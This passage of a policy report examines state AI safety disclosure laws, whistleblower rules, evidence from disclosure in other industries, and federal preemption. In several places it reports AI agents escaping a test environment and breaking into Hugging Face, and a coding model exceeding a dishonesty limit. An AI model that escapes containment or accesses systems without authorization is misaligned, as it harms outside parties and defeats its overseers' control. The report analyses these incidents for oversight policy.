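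Utah's bill covered more people but protected reports to fewer recipients. It would not have protected an employee who called the FBI or the attorney general without first writing to the AI office. It might not have protected an employee who told a manager in a meeting either, because internal reports had to go through a process the company had established, and only large developers had to establish one. The bill also would have let a company counterclaim for its legal fees if an employee sued without a reasonable basis or had made a recklessly false report. That would have discouraged some bad claims, but it could also have frightened an employee with a good claim against a company with far more lawyers.

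Employees would have had four years after the retaliation to sue, or two years after learning the relevant facts. The most valuable remedy was probably double back pay. If an engineer earning $400,000 a year lost her job and waited 18 months for a judgment, she could recover $1.2 million plus interest. That could decide whether she speaks up, even though it might affect her employer no more than a fine would.

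Neither law clearly protects independent contractors, such as the specialists who attacked Alder's safeguards and know exactly how many hours they worked. Neither law protects employees who go to a journalist or an outside researcher, even if the state has ignored their reports.

Legal protection may not be enough if a company discourages people from using it. KPBS reports that Bonta alleges OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, though no court has tested the allegation. An OpenAI employee who wanted to warn the state about the agents' message board in May 2026 might have struggled to show a substantial danger of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. It would have been easier to report that OpenAI was breaking its safety plan, if the plan contained specific enough commitments.

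## Whether disclosure makes companies safer: evidence from other industries

An AI company can publish an honest safety plan and report every critical safety incident on time without its models becoming safer. For disclosure to improve safety, somebody has to use the information in a way that affects the company, or the company has to change because it expects somebody to.

Other industries have had disclosure laws for decades, and researchers have measured what happened afterwards to pollution, identity theft, workplace injuries and food poisoning. The results range from large improvements to harm.

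### How disclosure could reduce harm

A hygiene grade in a restaurant window is the simplest example of how disclosure can improve safety. Passers-by who see a C and know what it means can eat next door. The owner expects to lose them, so she cleans the kitchen. The grade would give her no reason to clean if it hung in the back office, if nobody knew what a C meant, or if hers were the only restaurant in town.

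Some possible audiences for AI disclosures are unlikely to get the information in time, while others would have little reason or power to act on it.

| Audience | What they could do | Weakest step in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Switch to another product | Acting, because switching barely reduces their own risk from a catastrophe |
| Investors | Sell, or press managers for changes | Acting, because most of the cost of a disaster would fall on other people |
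| Regulators | Investigate, sue or propose new rules | Acting, because the offices that receive reports have few powers |
| Courts | Award damages or order changes | Receiving the information, because judges see nothing until somebody sues |
| Rival companies | Fix the same flaw in their own systems | Receiving the information, because incident reports are confidential |

A diner can avoid a dirty restaurant's food by eating elsewhere, but someone who switches chatbots because they dislike how OpenAI handles biological risk is no safer from a terrorist who keeps using ChatGPT. Child safety is closer to the restaurant case, because a parent who reads a worrying child protection plan can keep their own child off the product.

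Bommasani and colleagues point out that existing agencies might not need new powers over AI to deal with the risks that a reporting system uncovers. California's attorney general did something like this when he sued OpenAI under the state's general law on unfair competition, though the Hugging Face attack was already public by then and no incident report had revealed it.

A disclosure law can also work without any readers, if having to write a plan makes managers notice a problem they had ignored.

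### Factories that had to write plans

In the 1990s, 14 states required manufacturers to review how they used toxic chemicals and to write their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. These laws are probably the closest parallel to SB 53's safety plan requirement, because both let companies decide what goes in their plans.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared factories in those states with factories elsewhere, using data on just over 31,000 factories. Those that had to plan cut their toxic releases by more and were more likely to change their production to create less waste. In *When Management-Based Regulation Goes Global*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Cary Coglianese puts the extra decline at 30 percent for certain kinds of pollution.

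That is a big effect for laws that ordered no reductions. Massachusetts did not even require companies to carry out their plans. Planning was meant to make managers think harder and find solutions that regulators could not have specified. The same could happen in AI. An engineer at Birch who has to write the section on protecting model weights might discover that nobody at the company is in charge of protecting them.

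But the effect tapered off about six years after a state adopted its law. Coglianese and a colleague interviewed managers in Massachusetts, and quite a few said planning had become largely paperwork once they had made the cheapest and easiest changes. Large AI developers may reach that stage sooner, because several had written voluntary plans well before SB 53. The law would probably have the most effect on a newcomer that had never written a plan.

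SB 53 also differs from the Massachusetts law by making it illegal for a company to break its plan. Coglianese argues that enforcing plans would punish companies for setting ambitious goals, which is Alder's problem. If factories set ambitious goals because they faced no penalty for missing them, Bennear's result may overstate what SB 53 can achieve. But managers would find it harder to treat a plan as paperwork if breaking it could cost the company $1 million.

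Bennear's pollution figures come from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of factories' self-reported releases. Another study of pollution plans, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, argues that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them. Some of the decline might therefore reflect a change in reporting rather than in pollution. Published AI test results have the same weakness, and SB 53 gives California no inspectors to check them.

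Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, still recommend this kind of regulation for AI because they think AI systems vary too much and change too fast for fixed rules. For instance, a ban on using race as an input would not stop a model from discriminating by zip code. They compare a planning law to a dog's leash, which allows some freedom but protects other people only if somebody holds it firmly.

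As Coglianese admits in The Regulatory Review, lawmakers choose laws that require companies to plan when it is impossible to measure outcomes or prescribe solutions, and those same conditions make it hard for them to tell whether a company is planning sincerely.

### Letters about stolen data

Breach-notification laws are a closer parallel to incident-reporting requirements. California's took effect in 2003, and 44 other states had followed by the end of 2009. Because the states acted at different times, researchers could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one.

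*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) found that these laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1 percent. The estimate is based on complaints victims made to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009, and controls for income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud. A draft of the paper, which had a slightly lower estimate of 5.7 percent, gives a range of 1.7 to 9.8 percent, so the true effect could be quite small. Stricter laws, such as those that let victims sue, did no better than weaker ones.

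The draft offers some reasons for the modest result. One is that consumers mostly failed to act. After a breach at ChoicePoint, a data broker, fewer than 10 percent of the 163,000 people affected used the free credit monitoring offered to them, and a separate survey found that 44 percent of identity-theft victims had ignored breach letters. Another is that companies could often absorb the cost. The retailer TJ Maxx reported costs of $178 million from a breach involving more than 47 million customer records, and a year later its quarterly profits were up 47 percent.

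These consumers had received a letter about their own data and could protect themselves with a phone call, but someone who reads an AI company's safety plan has no comparable way to protect themselves.

A later study suggests that who gets the notice matters a lot. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2022) found that basic disclosure requirements and the right to sue had small effects, but that also requiring companies to notify state regulators reduced reports of identity theft by about 10 percent. This supports sending AI incident reports to an official even if the public never reads them. But state attorneys general can usually sue over a breach, while the emergency office that receives California's AI reports can only pass them on.

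Kesari also found that laws without an exclusion for low-risk breaches increased identity-theft reports by 4 percent. Perhaps people who received too many notification letters stopped reading them. Or the extra letters may have led more victims to notice and report a theft, in which case the laws did no harm. Either way, the finding is a reason to be careful about requiring companies to report every minor AI incident.

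Romanosky and colleagues did not use the number of breaches as their measure. Known breaches rose sharply after the laws passed because companies had to start disclosing them. California's count of AI incidents will be hard to interpret for the same reason. If it doubles in 2028, AI may have become more dangerous, or companies may have become better at finding and reporting incidents.

### Naming one company to warn the others

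The most encouraging evidence comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began sending local newspapers and trade magazines a press release whenever one of its inspections led to a large fine, generally at least $40,000.

This cutoff created a natural experiment. A factory fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first appeared in the newspaper. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this difference to measure how publicity affected other workplaces, and found that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson works, violations fell by 73 percent at workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometers, with smaller effects up to 50 kilometers away, and fewer workers were hurt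 or killed.

In a 2017 draft, Johnson found that workplaces improved only where unions were strong. Employers there seem to have feared that workers would use a press release about a nearby workplace to demand safer conditions. The American Economic Association notes that the decline of unions and local newspapers might weaken the policy today.

Few AI researchers belong to unions, but they have similar bargaining power because the leading companies compete for a small number of them and they can easily find another job. If they cared about a safety violation, their employer would have to care as well. Business customers could also respond to publicized violations. According to the Sanford School, Starbucks stopped buying from a flavoring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicized violations there.

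Johnson's result is still a poor guide to the likely effect of SB 53. OSHA publicized what its own inspectors had found, while AI companies report their own incidents confidentially. OSHA's publicity also surprised managers who had seldom thought about bad press, whereas reporters write about the leading AI companies every day. A closer equivalent would be an attorney general publishing a finding that a named company had broken its safety plan. No state had done that by early December 2026.

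Investors have sometimes reacted to disclosure too. Romanosky and colleagues summarize two studies of the Toxics Release Inventory. Hamilton found that the first publication of the data cut polluting companies' share prices by 0.3 percent, or about $4.1 million in market value per company. Konar and Cohen found that the companies whose shares fell most went on to reduce their emissions most. A similar reaction to AI companies' safety plans is less likely because investors have no common measure for comparing them, as they did with pounds of chemicals.

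### Grades in restaurant windows

In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in their windows. Jin and Leslie reported in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that inspection scores rose, customers started paying attention to hygiene, and hospitalizations for foodborne illness fell by about 20 percent. The drop in hospitalizations made restaurant grades the standard example of successful disclosure, and nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted them.

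Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reexamined the 20 percent figure in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They extended Jin and Leslie's data, which ran from 1995 to 1999, to cover 1983 to 2009, and found that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began. Hospitalizations in Los Angeles were already falling from a peak in 1994. They also found the same apparent effect when they applied the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading.

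Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply, but conceded that the drop was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles grades might have improved hygiene in neighboring counties too. A passing outbreak is a simpler explanation for the same pattern, though theirs could be true.

The findings about inspection scores and customers, which Ho and colleagues did not reexamine, are easier to believe. The Transparency Policy Project reports that, after the county introduced the cards, revenue rose 5.7 percent at restaurants with an A and fell 1 percent at those with a C. In San Francisco, researchers worked with the city and Yelp to show hygiene scores on the review site, where people choose restaurants. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that this reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by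 12 percent relative to others. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants reduced those intentions by a further 9 percent and made the restaurants less likely to receive a second warning.

So people respond to a simple warning they see while deciding. An AI safety plan is a long technical document on a page most users never visit. A child-safety grade in an app store would be much more like the Yelp warning. But restaurant grades come from inspectors, and no state has anyone to grade chatbots.

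### Surgeons and the sickest patients

Around 1990, New York and then Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery. The states adjusted the rates for how sick the patients were, but doctors know about risks that the adjustment leaves out. A surgeon could therefore improve her published record either by operating better or by turning away the patients most likely to die.

Dranove and co-authors concluded in 2003 that such report cards had made patients worse off overall. Ho and colleagues attribute this to hospitals' selection of patients. The information was accurate and people paid attention to it, but providers responded in the wrong way.

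AI developers also know more about their models than any published score can show. A company that wants a good record can drop a test its model would fail, or decide that the test doesn't apply, as xAI did when its coding model exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty. Similarly, Holden Karnofsky said that Anthropic's old policy gave people there a reason to conclude that models lacked dangerous capabilities.

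The comparison with surgeons is limited because a surgeon who refuses a risky operation may leave a patient to die, while an AI company that cancels a risky model to protect its record is doing what lawmakers want. The danger is that companies will choose easier tests rather than make safer models. States could reduce this danger by having someone else choose some of the tests.

### Near misses in the air and crashes on the road

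On 1 December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood their instructions. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

Partly in response, the federal government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send confidential reports of near misses and mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, warns people who can fix urgent hazards, and puts reports in a public database. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within 10 days can generally avoid a penalty for it. The system has collected more than two million reports. Nobody can say how many crashes it has prevented, because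 it covers the whole country, leaving no comparison group, and flying became safer for many other reasons.

Sidhu and colleagues find that no widely adopted system of this kind exists for AI. California also keeps its incident reports confidential, but without letting everyone else learn from them. Its duty to report also falls on companies, whereas NASA takes reports from the individual who made or saw the mistake. Individuals notice many incidents; in a study of generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of them.

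Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance, and it publishes much of the data. The reports do not include how far each company's cars have driven, so readers cannot tell from them whose cars crash most often per mile. Companies whose cars automatically send back more data tend to detect more crashes, and can look worse as a result. An AI developer with good monitoring would have the same problem if a state published only how many incidents each developer reported.

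An incident in San Francisco shows how a regulator can respond when it has the power to suspend a company's permits. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to the federal agency. California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned of it and suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month.

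Cruise later agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal agency and $500,000 to resolve a criminal case. Those sums were trivial for General Motors, but losing the permits took Cruise's driverless cars off California's roads. Frontier developers don't face a similar penalty because none of the three state AI laws requires them to hold a permit.

### Does mandated disclosure usually fail?

In 2011, law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider called mandatory disclosure a "spectacular failure", as quoted by Ho and colleagues. They argue that lawmakers like disclosure because it costs the government little and offends few people. In their view, each new form seems reasonable, but together the forms give people too much to read about loans, medical treatments and privacy. Most people don't read them, many who do can't understand them, and those who understand them still struggle to make a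 better decision.

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil had offered a partial answer in 2007. They argued that disclosure works when it is "targeted", giving people simple information when they make a decision. On this view, the disclosures that Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe failed mostly because they were badly designed. Their model example was restaurant grading in Los Angeles, but Ho and colleagues have since undermined the main evidence that grading improved health. The Yelp study supports the narrower claim that well-placed information changes what customers do.

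Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism is a very strong objection to requiring AI safety plans for ordinary users to read, but it applies less to a law written for specialists. Only a few companies have to publish these plans, so a dozen researchers, reporters and government lawyers could read every one, and it doesn't matter much that millions of users will not.

Fung, Graham and Weil's test is more useful here because it focuses on who will use the information to make a decision. A bank that spends $10 million a year on Alder's models could make independent testing a condition of its next contract. An attorney general could compare the plan with the company's conduct. Both would need specific information, such as the number of hours that outside specialists spent attacking the safeguards. A watchdog group can read the plan just as well, but the only decision it usually has to make is whether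 to complain.

### A handful of companies and very rare disasters

The studies above depend on many observations. Bennear studied tens of thousands of factories, and Romanosky and colleagues studied 50 states over eight years. Frontier AI has only a few large developers, and a plan that one of them publishes to comply with California's law is available everywhere, so there is no group of similar companies outside the law to compare them with.

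The effect of disclosure is even harder to measure when the harm is rare. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2 percent a year, and disclosure cuts it to 1 percent. Over 20 years, the chance of seeing no catastrophe would rise from about 67 percent to about 82 percent. Twenty years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that disclosure had reduced the risk, even though halving it would be a very large benefit.

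The threat of bad publicity also works differently for AI companies than for restaurants, which can lose customers over a poor grade, improve, and win them back. An AI company whose model killed thousands of people might not survive, and it already has good reason to avoid that. Disclosure is more likely to change how companies handle smaller failures, such as an agent that leaves its test environment without hurting anyone. This is another reason to include near misses in reporting laws, since a company can be embarrassed by many of them and still learn from each one.

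One advantage of having so few large frontier developers is that a state could examine each of them in detail with a modest staff, without needing publicity as a substitute. OSHA and the states that work alongside it inspect less than 1 percent of workplaces in a year, so they rely on publicity to influence the rest.

### False assurance

Some disclosure may be worse than none, because a published safety plan can lead people to believe the risk is under control. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about six weeks after OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework. Anyone who took the framework as evidence that OpenAI could contain its agents would have been mistaken.

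Restaurant grades carry a similar danger. By 2003, 83 percent of restaurants in Los Angeles County had an A, up from 58 percent when the program began, according to the Transparency Policy Project. Kitchens may have become cleaner, or inspectors more generous. Ho and colleagues cite an earlier study by Ho, which found that grading distorted how New York City used its enforcement staff and that inspectors differed so much that the grades were unreliable. Relying on such grades could leave diners no safer.

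Passing a disclosure law can also falsely reassure lawmakers, who may feel that they have dealt with the problem and lose interest in stronger rules. That has not happened in California so far. Within a year of signing SB 53, Newsom was asking for proposals on outside evaluators and a "kill switch". But it took a major break-in to prompt him, and a state without one might have left its law alone.

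The objection is strongest where nobody checks what a company publishes, and lawmakers could at least make sure readers know that. In the United States, a dietary supplement that advertises certain health benefits must carry a notice that the Food and Drug Administration has not evaluated the claim. A safety plan could carry a similar notice until an independent auditor has examined it. Many people ignore the notice on supplements, so this would be only a small improvement.

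### What has happened in AI so far

SB 53 has been in force for only 11 months, so the direct evidence consists of a few cases. In the case that best supports disclosure, OpenAI's public admission about the Hugging Face attack led its rival Anthropic to search its own records, disclose similar break-ins and tighten its testing.

Anthropic understood the information and could act on it at once, but it had learned about the attack from a public statement that SB 53 did not require. If OpenAI had sent only a confidential report to the state, Anthropic might not have known to look.

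Other cases are less encouraging. The Midas Project read OpenAI's and xAI's plans and identified apparent violations, but it could only publicize them. OpenAI already had a published plan when its staff saw warning signs in May and June 2026, but they kept running the tests.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend policies that generate evidence, because little exists. States could begin with something measurable long before a catastrophe, such as how quickly companies notice that an agent has escaped. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own test at least eight days after its agents began running commands there. If every large developer had to publish that interval after each escape, researchers could see within a few years whether detection was getting faster. The figures would omit unnoticed escapes, so an auditor would also need to stage some escapes and record how many the company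 caught.

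## Federal preemption, free speech and trade secrets

Even if state legislators continue to support these laws, Congress can preempt them, which means overriding them with federal law, and courts can strike them down for forcing companies to speak or for taking their trade secrets. By early December 2026, neither had happened to the laws in California, New York or Illinois.

### What the executive order can do without Congress

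On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order against what he called excessive state regulation of AI. An executive order binds federal officials but cannot repeal a state statute, so the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) consists mostly of assignments:

- The attorney general had 30 days to form a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws.
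- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, including any that compel AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
- Commerce had to make states with such laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband program, as far as federal law allows. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions for their own grants.
- Once Commerce had published its list, the Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
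- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.

Companies still have to meet their duties under SB 53. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the order with airline deregulation, where Congress barred states from regulating fares and routes. Without a statute like that, the administration has to win in court. MS NOW's *Justice Department launches “task force” to attack state regulation of AI* quotes Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, as saying the president has "no free-standing authority" to challenge state AI laws or punish states for them.

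The arguments named in the order look weak against a disclosure law. One is that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, but in 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though almost all of that pork came from other states. SB 53 treats Californian and outside developers alike and bans no sales. Another is that existing federal regulations preempt state laws, but none covers AI safety plans, so SB 53 has little to conflict with. The FTC's theory would not help much either, because SB 53 regulates what a company discloses, not what its models answer.

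The threat to funding may matter more, because a state that relies on federal grants might drop a bill without waiting for a judge to rule on the funding condition.

### The task force's first year

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the AI Litigation Task Force through an internal memo in January 2026, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. The clearest result so far is in Colorado, whose 2024 AI Act dealt with discrimination by AI systems rather than catastrophic risk. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both challenged the act in court. On 14 May, before any judge had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends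 No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits probably added to the pressure to replace the act, but Polis had wanted changes since he signed the original.

On 1 July, nearly four months after its deadline, the FTC voted to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. EPIC replied that the agency had no authority to preempt state law. By late November, neither the task force nor the FTC had obtained a court ruling that displaced a state AI law.

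The Justice Department now has a second AI task force with a different job. It coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and is the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

The White House has also changed its approach to safety. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The White House had called Utah's H.B. 286 unfixable, although that bill did not require an audit.

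### The child-safety exception

The order protects state child-safety laws less than is sometimes said. Its exception for them, in section 8(b), limits only what Trump's advisers may recommend that Congress preempt. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI … What Does it Mean?* explains that the exception does not apply to the task force or the funding conditions. The Justice Department could therefore sue a state over its chatbot law for children and still be following the order.

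H.B. 286 is a harder case because it put child safety and catastrophic risk in one bill. The exception covers lawful state AI laws "relating to" child safety protections. Read broadly, it would have covered the whole act because of the child protection plan. It seems more natural to apply the exception only to that plan, so the advisers could still ask Congress to preempt the public safety plan. Neither reading would have prevented the White House from lobbying against the bill, since the exception does not apply to lobbying.

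The bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, could avoid this problem by putting the child safety rules and the catastrophic risk rules in separate bills. The child safety bill would then clearly fit the exception, and a court that struck down one law would leave the other in force. But the catastrophic risk rules might attract less support without Adam Raine's story.

### The case for one national rule

The tech industry's main argument is cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group's economist expects from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions. It also covers state AI laws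 in general, so it provides almost no evidence about three statutes that apply to a handful of very large developers.

CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, also worries about conflicting duties. In Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, he gives the example that some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. That would be a real problem, but most of the federal proposals would not solve it because they would leave child-safety laws in place.

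The frontier laws are much easier to reconcile. A company that reports an incident within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline, and one safety plan can serve all three states. This could change if 20 more states each wrote their own definition of a critical safety incident.

National security is the best argument for federal control. If a foreign government stole a model's weights, California officials could not use classified intelligence to judge the threat or respond to it abroad. Sensitive reports are also more likely to leak if companies send them to several state offices. These are strong reasons for the federal government to receive incident reports, but weaker reasons to stop states from requiring them, at least until a federal office exists to take them.

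The states' most effective reply is that Congress has passed nothing to replace their laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. The White House tried again in March 2026 with a legislative framework. The framework would preempt state laws that "impose undue burdens" and opposes creating a new federal body to regulate AI (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*).

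Fiefia made a partial concession in a debate with Schruers on 1 December. He said states should keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. That would give the federal government roughly half of what H.B. 286 covered. He still plans to reintroduce the legislation in the coming session, which makes sense if he does not expect Congress to act soon.

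### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill came out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft they had released in June. That draft would have imposed a three-year preemption of state laws on how companies build AI models. LawAI, the legal research group, thought Congress should not pass the draft, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

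The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the states' threshold of 10^26 operations but a different financial test. It defines a large frontier developer as one that, over the previous three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. This would cover a well-funded laboratory with few customers, which the states' $500 million revenue test misses.

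A large developer would have to publish a safety plan within a year of the law's enactment and follow it, even if the developer had had no incidents. The plan would cover topics similar to those in SB 53, but a new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements. Those requirements could prevent plans as vague as the one from Birch, the invented company that promised only "appropriate methods".

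Each large developer would also have to get a yearly audit of whether it had followed its plan and publish a redacted copy of the results. The company would choose and pay the auditor but could not make the fee depend on the findings.

The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would face a second check. A licensed independent verification organization would assess at least every six months whether the company's precautions were good enough, so Birch could fail even if it had followed its plan. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but there is no agreed way to weigh, for example, faster drug discovery against a small chance of an engineered pandemic.

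The bill's incident rules are much broader than California's. They would cover any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt, and any unauthorized access to its weights. OpenAI would very probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, although the bill does not define "loss of control". Like the state laws, the bill requires a report after an incident but no post-incident plan.

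| Subject | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum standards for safety plans | None | Set by the Commerce Department | Federal |
| Outside checks | None required | Yearly audit, plus assessments of the largest developers | Federal |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable only if somebody dies or is hurt | Always reportable | Federal |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | Federal |
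| False statements | Covers misleading statements about catastrophic risk anywhere | Covers knowing falsehoods in release reports | California |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day | Federal |

The daily penalty matters most for violations that last. A company that ignored part of its plan for a year could owe up to $365 million, compared with $1 million if California treated the failure as one violation.

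The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. None of the three states gives an official this power.

### Which state laws would survive

Section 9(b) of the July text bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the provision targeted closely related state laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

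The word "new" could be read in two ways. If it means duties created after the federal law, SB 53 would survive, which the sponsors plainly did not intend. If it means duties beyond the federal ones, a state might be able to keep a law that copied the federal requirements and enforce it in its own courts.

States would keep laws that do not single out AI developers, so California could probably continue its unfair competition suit against OpenAI. They would also keep laws that specifically protect minors from harm by AI systems. If Utah had passed H.B. 286, it would have lost its requirements for public safety plans and critical safety incident reports but probably kept those for child protection plans and child safety incident reports. It would probably also have kept the whistleblower section, which falls outside the three areas.

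The sponsors had narrowed the preemption considerably since June. That was enough to win the support of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, objected that preemption would start immediately, while the market for outside assessors would take years to set up. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, California would also have to stop enforcing its rules on safety plans that day, a year before the federal plans were due on 1 March 2028.

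At the December debate, Fiefia complained that a three-year freeze on state laws is "a lifetime in AI". That freeze was in the June draft. The July bill would have preempted state laws on fewer subjects but with no end date, so it would have restricted states for longer on those subjects.

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would change Section 9(b) to preempt state laws weaker than the federal one and leave more protective ones in force. She had not released the full text by 29 November, and Obernolte had not formally joined the new version by 4 December.

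Under a federal floor, someone has to decide which law is more protective. SB 53 is weaker than the July text on most of the subjects in the table and stronger on false statements. If a court compared the laws as a whole, California could lose its broader ban on misleading statements. If it compared them rule by rule, companies would follow the federal deadline for incident reports and California's ban on misleading statements. The rule-by-rule method would protect the public better but leave companies with some of the patchwork they want Congress to remove.

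### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Two stronger federal proposals appeared in early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent verification organizations.

The SAFE AI Act, by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The government could also limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities. Maloy is a Republican from Utah, which makes this the only one of the three bills with formal support from both parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

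Hashim and colleagues point out that none of the three bills would now preempt stronger state laws. This is a big change from September, when a draft by Senate negotiators would have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

None of the three is close to passing. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January must start again in the next one.

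Democrats will control both chambers of Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Representative Ted Lieu, who is joining the House Democratic leadership, would reject a bill that bars states from setting stricter rules than the federal ones. Broad preemption is therefore unlikely to pass the House. But Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, so the state laws may remain the only binding rules of their kind for some time.

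### When a state may compel a company to speak

The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, which companies also have. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that forces someone to express a view. The state must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and most laws fail this test.

Facts about a company's own products get less protection. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no fee if they lost. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to mention that they might still owe court costs. States can generally require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it sells, as long as the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and not unduly burdensome.

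The word "uncontroversial" limits this considerably. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), California required clinics that opposed abortion to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The notice was true, but the Supreme Court ruled against the state because it concerned services the clinics did not provide and because abortion was a controversial subject.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is the precedent that most worries supporters of SB 53. California required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about posts in those categories. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, rejected the state's argument that this was only transparency. It reasoned that deciding whether a post is hate speech means taking a position on a political dispute,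 so the reports compelled opinions. The court also found that the reports were not commercial speech, because they did not advertise anything or propose a sale, and it applied strict scrutiny. California later agreed not to enforce those provisions, but companies still had to post their terms of service.

#### The safety plan

A safety plan looks more like terms of service than like a report on hate speech. The company describes its procedures in its own words and chooses its own risk thresholds. If it thinks talk of AI catastrophe is overblown, it can say so in the plan. The duty to follow the plan regulates conduct, which the First Amendment protects much less than speech.

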